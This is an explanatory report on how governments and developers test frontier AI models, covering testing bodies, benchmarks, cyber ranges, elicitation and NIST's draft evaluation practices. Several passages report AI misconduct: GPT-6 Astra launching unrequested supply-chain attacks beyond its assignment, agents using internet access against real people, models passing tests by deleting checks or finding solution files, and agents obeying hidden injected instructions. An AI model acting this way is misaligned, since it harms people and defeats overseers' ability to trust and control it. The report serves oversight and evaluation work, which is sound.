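# Government safety tests for frontier AI models, risk management frameworks and mandatory reporting

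## What government AI tests are and who runs them

Several governments now test the most capable AI models themselves, often before the models are released to the public. The testers check whether a model could help someone break into a computer network or make a chemical or biological weapon, and whether its developer's safeguards would hold against a determined user. Britain and the United States set up the first public bodies for this work in late 2023. Companies now use such tests when deciding whether to release a model, and some laws require them to report the results to the government. However, most of the testing bodies have no legal power to require anyone to provide a model.

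### Basic terms

A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Mythos, from the American company Anthropic, was one in the spring of 2026. Tom's Hardware, in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, noted reports that Mythos had led the White House to consider a compulsory review before release. A definition that changes with the technology is awkward to write into law, so laws often use training compute instead, which is the amount of calculation used to make the model. Developers can measure training compute before the model is tested.

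An *evaluation* is any structured measurement of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what others can make it do. For example, an evaluator might give a model a program with ten planted bugs and count how many it finds, or check whether it acknowledges the ones it missed.

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers. In October 2026, the company Scale AI released DualChem, a benchmark it had developed with a testing centre at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or bad purposes. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale tested about 30 frontier models; they answered correctly about half the time, and the best scored roughly 67 per cent. The company keeps the questions private because a model trained on them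 can score well without having the ability being tested. This also makes the scores hard for outsiders to check.

DualChem also provides evidence about *safeguards*, which are measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help, such as training it to refuse certain requests or filtering its answers before they reach the user. Accuracy on the 600 questions shows what a model knows about chemistry, and its refusals show how much of that knowledge a stranger can get out of it. Scale found that models usually still answered questions they recognised as potentially dangerous.

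*Red-teaming* is testing in which people or programs try to make a model cause harm or break its rules. A red team changes its approach when an attempt fails, unlike a benchmark, which puts the same questions to every model. In slides for its advisory committee, NIST (2026) described a program that evolves attacks on AI agents (models that act through software tools) and records how much effort it takes to break each one. NIST said it built the program because fixed security benchmarks often overestimate how well a model withstands an attacker who adapts.

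*Elicitation* is the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance, through tools, prompts and computing power. A model that fails to break into a practice server in one attempt may succeed if testers give it a command line, a file for notes and fifty attempts. A low score therefore means little unless one knows how hard the testers tried. A *harness* is the software that supplies a model with its tools, memory and instructions.

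### Tests, standards, frameworks and rules

Public debate about AI testing often confuses four kinds of document. One is a *test*, which consists of tasks, a procedure and a scoring method, and produces a result about a particular model. DualChem is a test, and it does not oblige anyone to do anything.

A *technical standard* sets out how to do a task so that different people do it the same way and can compare their results. It does not judge any particular model. NIST's draft guidelines on automated evaluations, AI 800-2, are similar, but they are one agency's advice, whereas the members of a standards organisation normally agree on the text of a full standard. NIST is preparing "zero drafts", including one on testing and evaluation, for such organisations to take up. Standards are voluntary unless a contract or law requires them.

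A *voluntary risk management framework* is a documented process for finding, measuring and treating risks. NIST publishes a general one, the AI Risk Management Framework. Developers of frontier models also write their own frameworks, which state which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do when one appears. Neither the test nor the standard specifies how to respond to a test result, so an organisation uses its framework to decide.

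A *binding rule* is an enforceable statute, regulation or order. American developers faced one early in 2024, when they were to start reporting safety tests to the government (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). The requirement came from President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

A measure's title does not reliably show which kind it is. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, called for a "framework", but that framework is an arrangement for giving the government early access to models. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers can decline to take part, and the order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing. Official language can also make a demand sound like a legal duty. In October 2026 the Super Intelligence Force,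 a White House task force on AI, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, but a task force's demand becomes a duty only when a law backs it. Hoefer (2026) recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that NIST and two security agencies soon afterwards published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing.

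An invented case shows how the four connect. Larkfield, a fictitious developer, has trained a model with the name Heron.

1. Larkfield's staff run Heron through a test of 40 practice break-ins, and it succeeds at 31.
2. They follow a published standard that fixes the model's tools, the number of attempts and what counts as a success. A government institute repeats the test, gets 30, and can be fairly confident that it has measured the same thing.
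3. Larkfield's own framework sets a *capability threshold*, a level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards, at 25. Heron is over it. The company delays the release by six weeks, builds a filter against requests for attack code, and has a red team attack the filter.
4. A law obliges developers whose models exceed a certain training compute to send their test results to a government office. Larkfield files a report with the score of 31, the threshold and a description of the filter.

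Larkfield might not send the same report if the law didn't require it, and without the framework, a result of 31 wouldn't commit the company to any action. An error in the test does more damage than the absence of the law or the framework, because both rely on the test result. If the staff had given Heron no tools and only one attempt at each break-in, it might have managed 12. Larkfield would then have released it with no filter, in full compliance with its framework, and truthfully reported the result to the government.

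Larkfield chose the figure of 25 itself, a detail drawn from real practice. Evidence to a British parliamentary inquiry in 2026 showed that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*.

### The bodies and their powers

**United States.** NIST, part of the Department of Commerce, develops measurement methods and helps industry write standards. It has no power to regulate AI developers. The US AI Safety Institute opened within NIST after Executive Order 14110 to develop testing, evaluations and guidelines (NIST, 2024). In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which NIST (2025) described as industry's main point of contact in government.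 Lutnick complained that national security had been used as a pretext for regulation, but FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* judged that the job stayed more or less the same.

In late September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", as TechRadar reported in *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. By late October the centre's name had changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Most of its published work still uses the name CAISI.

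CAISI cannot compel a developer to do anything. Companies let it test their models before release under individual agreements, "on a voluntary basis", in NIST's words. The centre also has no statute of its own, which helps explain how a cabinet secretary could remake it by announcement. According to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre currently leads unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that may threaten national security, and also represents American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. To get expertise it lacks, it chairs TRAINS, a task force on national security testing whose members include the National Security Agency and the Departments of War, Energy and Homeland Security.

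The centre is small for this workload. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. The Associated Press also reported in November 2026 that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, although it still issued guidance, such as October's incident practices. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political pressure could alter or mute the centre's findings, while others expect it to gain prominence and perhaps more money.

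**United Kingdom.** The AI Security Institute began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in February 2025. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit its pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities, but point out that it has no legal power to make companies share models and relies on their goodwill. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists the same weakness among ten gaps in British safeguards in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). It wants a separate regulator, rather than the institute, to hold the missing powers. The regulator could pause risky training or prohibit a release, and the institute would supply the technical evidence. The government had meanwhile promised the institute a further £120 million (AFP, *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI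 risks*), which pays for more testing but does not give it a legal right to access companies' models.

**European Union.** The AI Office is part of the European Commission. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can compel developers of general-purpose models to provide documents, and it can evaluate a model itself and impose fines. It could first use these powers in August 2026.

**China.** TC260 is the committee that writes China's national cybersecurity standards, including those for generative AI. It is not a testing institute and cannot penalise developers. Its documents matter because the Cyberspace Administration of China, a regulator that can penalise developers, draws on them when deciding which AI services may open to the public.

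Singapore's AI Safety Institute is at Nanyang Technological University, Japan's is at a government agency for information technology, and South Korea's is at a state-funded electronics research institute. All three date from 2024. None of them can compel a developer, though South Korea's science ministry can under the country's AI Basic Act.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar organisations in ten countries besides Britain. Some compare methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, which has published a list of key practices and open questions, according to NIST.

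### From Bletchley to December 2026

- **November 2023:** AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England.
- **May 2024:** AI summit in Seoul.
- **August 2024:** The EU's AI Act enters into force; the US institute announces agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.
- **January 2025:** Trump repeals Executive Order 14110.
- **June 2025:** The US institute becomes CAISI.
- **July 2025:** The White House publishes America's AI Action Plan.
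- **January 2026:** South Korea's AI Basic Act takes effect.
- **5 May 2026:** Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to let CAISI test models before release.
- **2 June 2026:** Trump signs Executive Order 14409.
- **August 2026:** The White House completes its voluntary testing framework but does not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.
- **September 2026:** Trump and AI companies sign a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors.
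- **October 2026:** Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force.
- **3 November 2026:** Democrats win majorities in both houses of Congress, an outcome whose effects on AI bills Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) follow in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.
- **10 November 2026:** Two members of the House introduce the American AI Security Act.
- **18 November 2026:** The Commons committee publishes *Guardrails for growth*.
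- **December 2026:** US officials and AI companies meet to discuss carrying out the September accord, as reported in iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026).

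## How government institutes test a frontier model

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026, before the model's release in mid-November, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. The institute connected the model to a simulated company network and told it to take control of the research department's Windows computers. The model succeeded in all 12 attempts. AISI published the results on 1 December.

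Before a test like this, the institute needs the developer's agreement and a suitable version of the model. It then chooses what to measure, runs the test, scores it and tells the developer what it found. Finally, it may publish the results.

### The agreement and the model

AISI receives models before release under voluntary agreements with the major developers. Its American counterpart, CAISI, had announced five such agreements by May 2026. The first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, date from August 2024, and CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reported. CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026.

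The American agreements cover testing before and after release, as well as other research. When CAISI announced the three new agreements, it had already completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased.

Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards, and AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards disabled. The public version of a model may refuse to attack a network, and a tester who sees only refusals learns very little about what the model could do if someone got around its safeguards. Tests with safeguards reduced or removed don't measure what an ordinary customer can get from the product, so institutes test safeguards separately.

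The American agreements also support testing in classified environments. Some tasks are secret because testing whether a model knows a weapons detail may require including that detail in the question. Work on the government's classified cyber benchmark also needs a classified environment. Evaluators from other parts of government can take part in CAISI's tests and regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, the interagency group that CAISI chairs.

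### Question sets and laboratory tasks

The institutes focus on abilities that affect national security, chiefly cyberattack and biological and chemical weapons. Outside partners can help build the tests. For DualChem, the set of 600 chemistry questions, Scale AI asked the government which area to start with, and it chose chemistry.

A question set is the quickest kind of test to run, because a model can answer hundreds of questions in an afternoon. Experts compiled the DualChem questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. DualChem covers realistic tasks such as synthesising a protein, whereas earlier chemistry benchmarks focused on openly harmful requests. Scale's researchers expected models to answer more readily when the benefit was high and the risk low, but they found no such pattern, FedScoop reported.

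Governments most want to know a model's *uplift*, meaning how much it adds to what a person could already do. A question set gives only indirect evidence of this, because a model may correctly describe a synthesis to a novice who still lacks skills that a written answer can't teach. Testers can get closer by asking the model to write or correct a full laboratory procedure and having a specialist judge the result. The most direct measurement is a trial in which some novices work with the model and others have only the internet. Such trials are expensive and too slow to fit easily into the few days or weeks before a release.

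### Cyber challenges

Cyber ability is easier to test directly, because the whole task can take place on computers. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden string of text, the "flag". The model succeeds if it retrieves the flag, so nobody has to judge the quality of its answer.

AISI sorts its challenges by difficulty, from tasks for people without technical training to tasks for experts. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed 73 per cent of the expert tasks on average, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

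AISI also uses its collection of short cyber tasks to estimate a *time horizon*, the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, would succeed 80 per cent of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months.

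The tasks were too easy to measure the full ability of the next models. Only six tasks in the collection take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* therefore leaves open whether Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 represent a single jump or the start of a faster trend. Answering that question would require harder tasks.

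### Network ranges

A capture-the-flag challenge tests one skill at a time, but a real intrusion may take dozens of steps across many machines. A *cyber range* is a simulated network on which a model must carry out the whole attack. AISI's range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete them.

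Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026. It completed an average of 22 steps across all ten attempts, so the seven failed attempts averaged about 18. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

A second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an attack on operational technology, the systems that run industrial equipment. Mythos Preview failed it in April, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial systems.

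| Published | Model | Range | Attempts that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
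| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

A checkpoint is a saved version of a model. With only ten attempts, chance may explain part of the difference between 3 and 6, but the newer checkpoint also finished a range that no model had finished before. Differences between checkpoints complicate testing before release, because an institute may test one version and the developer may later release a better one under the same name.

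The ranges "The Last Ones" and "Cooling Tower" had no defenders, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. AISI also expected undefended ranges to become so easy that they would no longer distinguish between the best models.

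AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, the range that GPT-6.2 Astra solved in November, with the American security company SpecterOps. It was meant to be a harder test. The network belongs to a fictitious company that does sensitive commercial research. It has separate domains for corporate, management and research systems, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and automated protection on its machines. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the network as having no intentionally planted route to compromise. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and didn't find a complete route. AISI had expected no public model to solve the range in 2026.

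The models started on an attacker's computer with network access and no login details. AISI told them only their objective, which was to recover the stored, scrambled form of the research administrator's password. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run, while GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and $429, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Another GPT-6 Astra run ended early because of an unrelated technical fault.

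The test was easier than AISI intended. A misconfigured router let the models forge connections that seemed to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected servers without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. The result therefore shows what the models can do once an attacker is inside the network. Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the next version will correct the error and test starting positions both inside and outside the network.

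AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that makes it harder to steal login credentials, because it worked badly on simulated machines. The network had no staff watching for intruders, no cloud services and no real users. These problems weaken the comparison between models less than they weaken the absolute result. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same head start and failed every time, so something important changed between it and the Astra models. So far the range has produced results only for OpenAI's models, although in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) AISI promises tests of models from other companies.

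### How hard the testers try

All these numbers depend on elicitation. Its most visible part is the budget of *tokens*, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. AISI allows 2.5 million tokens per task when it estimates time horizons, up to 50 million for its harder capture-the-flag challenges, and 100 million for "The Last Ones". Mythos Preview's results were still improving as it approached that last limit.

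GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens. A limit of 2.5 million would have ended such a run about 3 per cent of the way through, and AISI might have reported that the network was safe from the model. AISI keeps the low limit for measuring time horizons because a fixed budget makes models from different years comparable, and because without it recent models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. A government needs the fixed budget to measure how fast abilities are growing, but a larger one to decide how worried to be about a particular model.

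Results also depend on the harness. AISI uses a simple one to measure time horizons and acknowledges that a stronger one would raise the scores. For Zero Energy, it warned that better software, a larger budget or a human guiding the model could improve on the published result. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, although criminals may be more likely to use them that way.

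Safety precautions during testing can make it harder to elicit a model's full capabilities. AISI used to give models internet access in some cyber tests because a real attacker would have it. In August 2026 it reported that agents had used that access to act against real people, and it paused its riskiest cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute resumed most testing around the start of October with live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access. All the Zero Energy runs took place with the internet off, which was a sensible precaution but took away something an attacker would normally have.

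### Scoring the result and the route

A range or capture-the-flag challenge has a clear end point, such as recovering a password, that a program can check. AISI also studied how the Astra models worked on Zero Energy, which a pass mark alone would not have shown. The models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen on its earlier ranges.

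A model can also reach the goal in an unacceptable way. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who has studied the evaluation of AI agents, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. Testers used to check only whether it had booked the right flight, so they would miss a serious mistake it made in the process.

In September 2026, AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra in a full simulation, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software that they trust and install. The model completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, although nobody had asked for it and the targets were outside its assignment, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

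Gooding notes in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI had presented Astra as better than its predecessor at respecting the boundaries of a task. AISI's figures indicate that it was worse, at least on these tasks. Filters on the public version might well block such an attack, but they would not change the model's tendency to try it, which a company that uses an agent inside its own systems has reason to care about. Unlike Zero Energy, which measured what the model can do when told, this test measured what it does without instruction.

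### Chinese models

CAISI can test models from the Chinese company DeepSeek without an agreement because they are *open-weight*, meaning anyone can download the numbers that make up a model and run it. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on rented cloud hardware in April 2026 and published its evaluation on 1 May. It used DeepSeek's recommended settings and first reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it had set the model up correctly.

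The evaluation covered nine benchmarks in five fields: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Six of them show the pattern, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 included for comparison.

| Benchmark | Task | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics | 96% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Difficult science questions | 90% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairing real software | 74% | 81% |
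| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | Abstract puzzles | 46% | 79% |
| PortBench | Rewriting a program in another language | 44% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 285 hard hacking challenges | 32% (estimated from a subset) | 71% |

To combine such scores, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations called item response theory. It treats the models as students and the tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

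pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

When ability equals difficulty, the model has an even chance of success. A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, weighting the five fields equally.

CAISI converted the abilities to a scale on which each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 12.5, so if DeepSeek V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 per cent of the time. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored close to GPT-5, which was about eight months old, which is why CAISI's headline finding was that DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed the frontier by about eight months.

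DeepSeek's own report had put its model level with American models that were only two months old. CAISI used two benchmarks whose tasks had been kept from developers, so no model could have trained on the answers, and this may partly explain the difference between the two evaluations. It can't explain all of it, because DeepSeek's model also did badly on the hacking challenges, which CAISI does not list among the protected benchmarks. The model seems to be strong at answering questions and weaker at long practical tasks, and the benchmarks DeepSeek chose favoured its strengths.

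CAISI has reasons to find American models ahead, since its work includes assessing international competition in AI. It committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, which guards against picking the ones where DeepSeek did worst. It also reported that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper to use than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. But outsiders cannot check PortBench, which CAISI built and has not released.

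AISI estimated a shorter lag for the same model. It compared open and closed models on cyber tasks alone and found that V4 Pro and another open model, GLM-5.2, performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. The institutes used different tasks and mixtures of subjects, so both figures may be right. AISI's is probably the better guide to how long it will be before a dangerous cyber ability is free to download.

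### Tests of safeguards and agent hijacking

Safeguard tests check whether a model can be made to give help it is supposed to refuse. The tester writes *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get past the model's refusals, and counts how often they work. Developers also run these tests. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in the company's own set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. A government red team can look for attacks missing from that set.

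In agent hijacking tests, the user is honest, but an attacker has hidden an instruction in an email or web page that the agent reads for the user. The instruction might tell the agent to send the user's passwords to a stranger. The tester records how often the agent obeys.

CAISI used both kinds of test in an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek's models, published in September 2025. It found that the models lagged behind American ones in security and performance. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models it tested, were on average 12 times more likely than agents running on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. In simulations, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails and ran malicious software. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

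In a 2025 hijacking test of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws. By combining them with agent hijacking, an attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI wrote in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) that it fixed the flaws within one business day of receiving the report.

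Meanwhile, AISI was attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. It sent the company more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, and OpenAI made changes and let the institute try again. Such exchanges give the public less to read than a benchmark score does, but they can make a product safer before anyone has agreed on what score would be safe enough. Fixes can also carry over to later models. OpenAI said it had tested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks found in earlier rounds to make sure they no longer worked.

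### What the public learns

AISI published the Zero Energy results with a technical report, the costs and a long list of limitations. The NCSC published advice alongside them. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. He did not take the test as proof that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation. He advised organisations to review any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier.

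In the United States, the public has learned less about these tests as models have become more capable. By August 2026, members of Congress were asking why CAISI had stopped publishing reports on AI systems' performance. In October, the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which cited The Information. A White House official said that coordination with the Commerce Department had been difficult and that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions about AI. The move could help the president's advisers use test results without giving anyone else more access to them.

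Secrecy is sometimes justified, because a detailed account of how a model broke into a network would also help criminals. But AISI has shown that an institute can publish a test's design, success rate and limitations without giving instructions for an attack. Outsiders need at least these details to judge whether the test was done carefully.

### What the developer decides

The agreements leave most of the important choices to the company. It decides whether to sign one, which models to hand over and at what stage, and whether to reduce the safeguards. CAISI's announcement in May mentioned no minimum testing period and no duty to postpone a release if the results were bad. It referred to "voluntary product improvements". Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra ended on 13 November and OpenAI released the model around then, which left little time to act on AISI's findings.

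Companies still have reasons to cooperate. An institute may find a flaw before it embarrasses them, and it offers knowledge of weapons and espionage that they cannot easily hire. They may also want government contracts. According to NIST, CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, to help evaluate AI when the government buys it.

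A foreign government can also affect Britain's access to models. In September 2026 AISI said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, reports followed that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, later confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Zero Energy results also show that AISI received GPT-6.2 Astra before release. Narayan was confident that the access would continue, but said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

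## How tests are standardised and whether results repeat

In the invented Larkfield case, a government institute repeated the company's test and got 30 successes, compared with the company's 31. Real testers can expect to come that close only if they fix the same test details in advance, and even then their scores will differ slightly by chance. Since January 2026, NIST and an international network of testing institutes have published advice on both test details and chance variation. None of it is binding, and most of it concerns question sets rather than long cyberattack simulations such as Zero Energy.

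### What two testers have to agree on

| What to fix | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Task version | Correcting a faulty question or adding a new one changes the test |
| Harness | Notes, retries and clearer error messages can turn a failure into a success |
| Tools | A model with internet access may look up the answers |
| Prompt | Wording that suits one model may confuse another |
| Sampling settings | They control how much chance enters into the model's choice of words |
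| Compute budget | A model usually scores higher if it can reason for longer |
| Number of runs | A single run may be lucky or unlucky |
| Scoring rule | Testers can count the average attempt or only the best one |
| Reporting format | Readers can't compare two results if one report leaves out the settings |

The scoring rule alone can greatly change a result. Suppose a model succeeds in one-fifth of its attempts at every task. A tester who averages the attempts reports 20 per cent. A tester who uses pass@10, which counts a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds, reports 89 per cent (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Both figures are correct, but the higher one is closer to what a patient attacker could achieve, while the lower one is more useful to a company that needs the model to work the first time.

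*Best Practice* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns of other differences that are harder to notice. A model's answers still vary when testers set its "temperature", which controls the randomness of its word choices, to zero, partly because of how the provider groups requests. Two providers may also offer the same open-weight model with different limits on text length, or store its numbers less precisely, which may reduce the model's abilities. The guide recommends recording the provider and comparing early results with the developer's published scores, much as CAISI did when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro.

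The prompt is the hardest item in the table to standardise. Testers must keep a prompt's wording the same to find out whether it works better on one model than on another. But a government that wants to know the most each model can do should give each one a prompt that suits it. The network advises testers to keep the scoring identical in every comparison, and to choose how strictly to standardise the prompt based on the purpose of the test.

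If testers keep adjusting a prompt until the model does well on certain questions, the model's score on those questions will be too high. The network suggests splitting a benchmark into separate sets: two to five questions for a first look, 70 to 80 per cent for tuning the prompt, and 20 to 30 per cent for the final score. Of DualChem's 600 questions, that would leave only 120 to 180 for the final score, making the score less precise. The network treats the percentages as a rule of thumb, and a large benchmark needs a smaller share for tuning.

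### NIST's draft practices, AI 800-2

CAISI released a draft of AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. In an automated evaluation, software, often another language model, grades the answers. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft reflects CAISI's experience of evaluating frontier models with American AI organisations. The draft is mainly for technical staff at organisations that develop, deploy or assess AI systems. NIST does not appear to have issued a final version by early December 2026, and the network's guide, published in July, cites the January draft.

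The steps below follow Smith (2026), *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, and Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026).

1. Evaluators write down which ability they want to measure and how they will use the result (practice 1.1). This helps them decide whether they need the model's average, best or worst performance.
2. They choose a benchmark and document what it measures, including whether it measures the ability directly or only something related to it (practice 1.2). They also consider whether the model might have trained on the questions.
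3. They design the protocol, which is the whole procedure from prompt to score (practice 2.1). NIST wants it to allow fair comparison between models, resemble real use, keep costs under control and, where the purpose requires it, get the model's best performance.
4. They write the code, run the test, keep track of the results and look for bugs (practices 2.2 to 2.4).
5. They analyse the results and report the uncertainty, for instance as a standard error or a confidence interval (practice 3.1).
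6. They share the details of the evaluation, and consider publishing results for individual questions as well as the overall score (practice 3.2). NIST describes the release of transcripts, the full records of what a model did, as an emerging practice.
7. They qualify their claims and don't extend them beyond what the benchmark covers (practice 3.3).

The aims in step 3 can conflict. Internet access makes a cyber test more realistic, but the model might use it to find a published solution to the challenge. CAISI considers this choice particularly consequential. Controlling cost also conflicts with getting the best performance, since a model that reasons for longer tends to do better but costs more to run.

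Much of step 4 is ordinary software engineering. In its guide, which builds on the NIST draft, the International Network recommends numbering each version of a test and starting with small trial runs. Testers should also read transcripts, especially of failed or odd runs, since a model may have misunderstood the instructions or made a formatting error. They should check high scores too, because models have passed tests by removing the checks they were failing or by finding solution files left in the test environment.

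The Princeton researchers liked the draft's structure but thought it gave reliability too little attention. They had tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, usually giving each model the same task five times. Models often succeeded on one run and failed on the next under identical conditions, and rewording an instruction without changing its meaning could also make them fail. Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily but reliability improved only slightly. These findings come from a limited set of benchmarks, and the researchers call them preliminary.

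They want NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement, whereas the draft lists the number of runs as a setting for evaluators to weigh against cost. Their argument is convincing for deciding whether to let an agent work unsupervised, because an agent that fails on the same tasks every time is easier to manage than one that fails on different tasks each time. A government assessing the danger of cyberattacks has less reason to care about consistency, since an attacker can try again, but it still needs repeated runs to find out how often an attack works.

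The Princeton team found that errors in a benchmark can distort measurements of reliability more than they distort accuracy. Some of the official answers in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, were wrong, so a model that solved one of those tasks and was rightly confident looked overconfident. When the researchers removed the tasks with known errors, almost every model appeared better at predicting its own failures.

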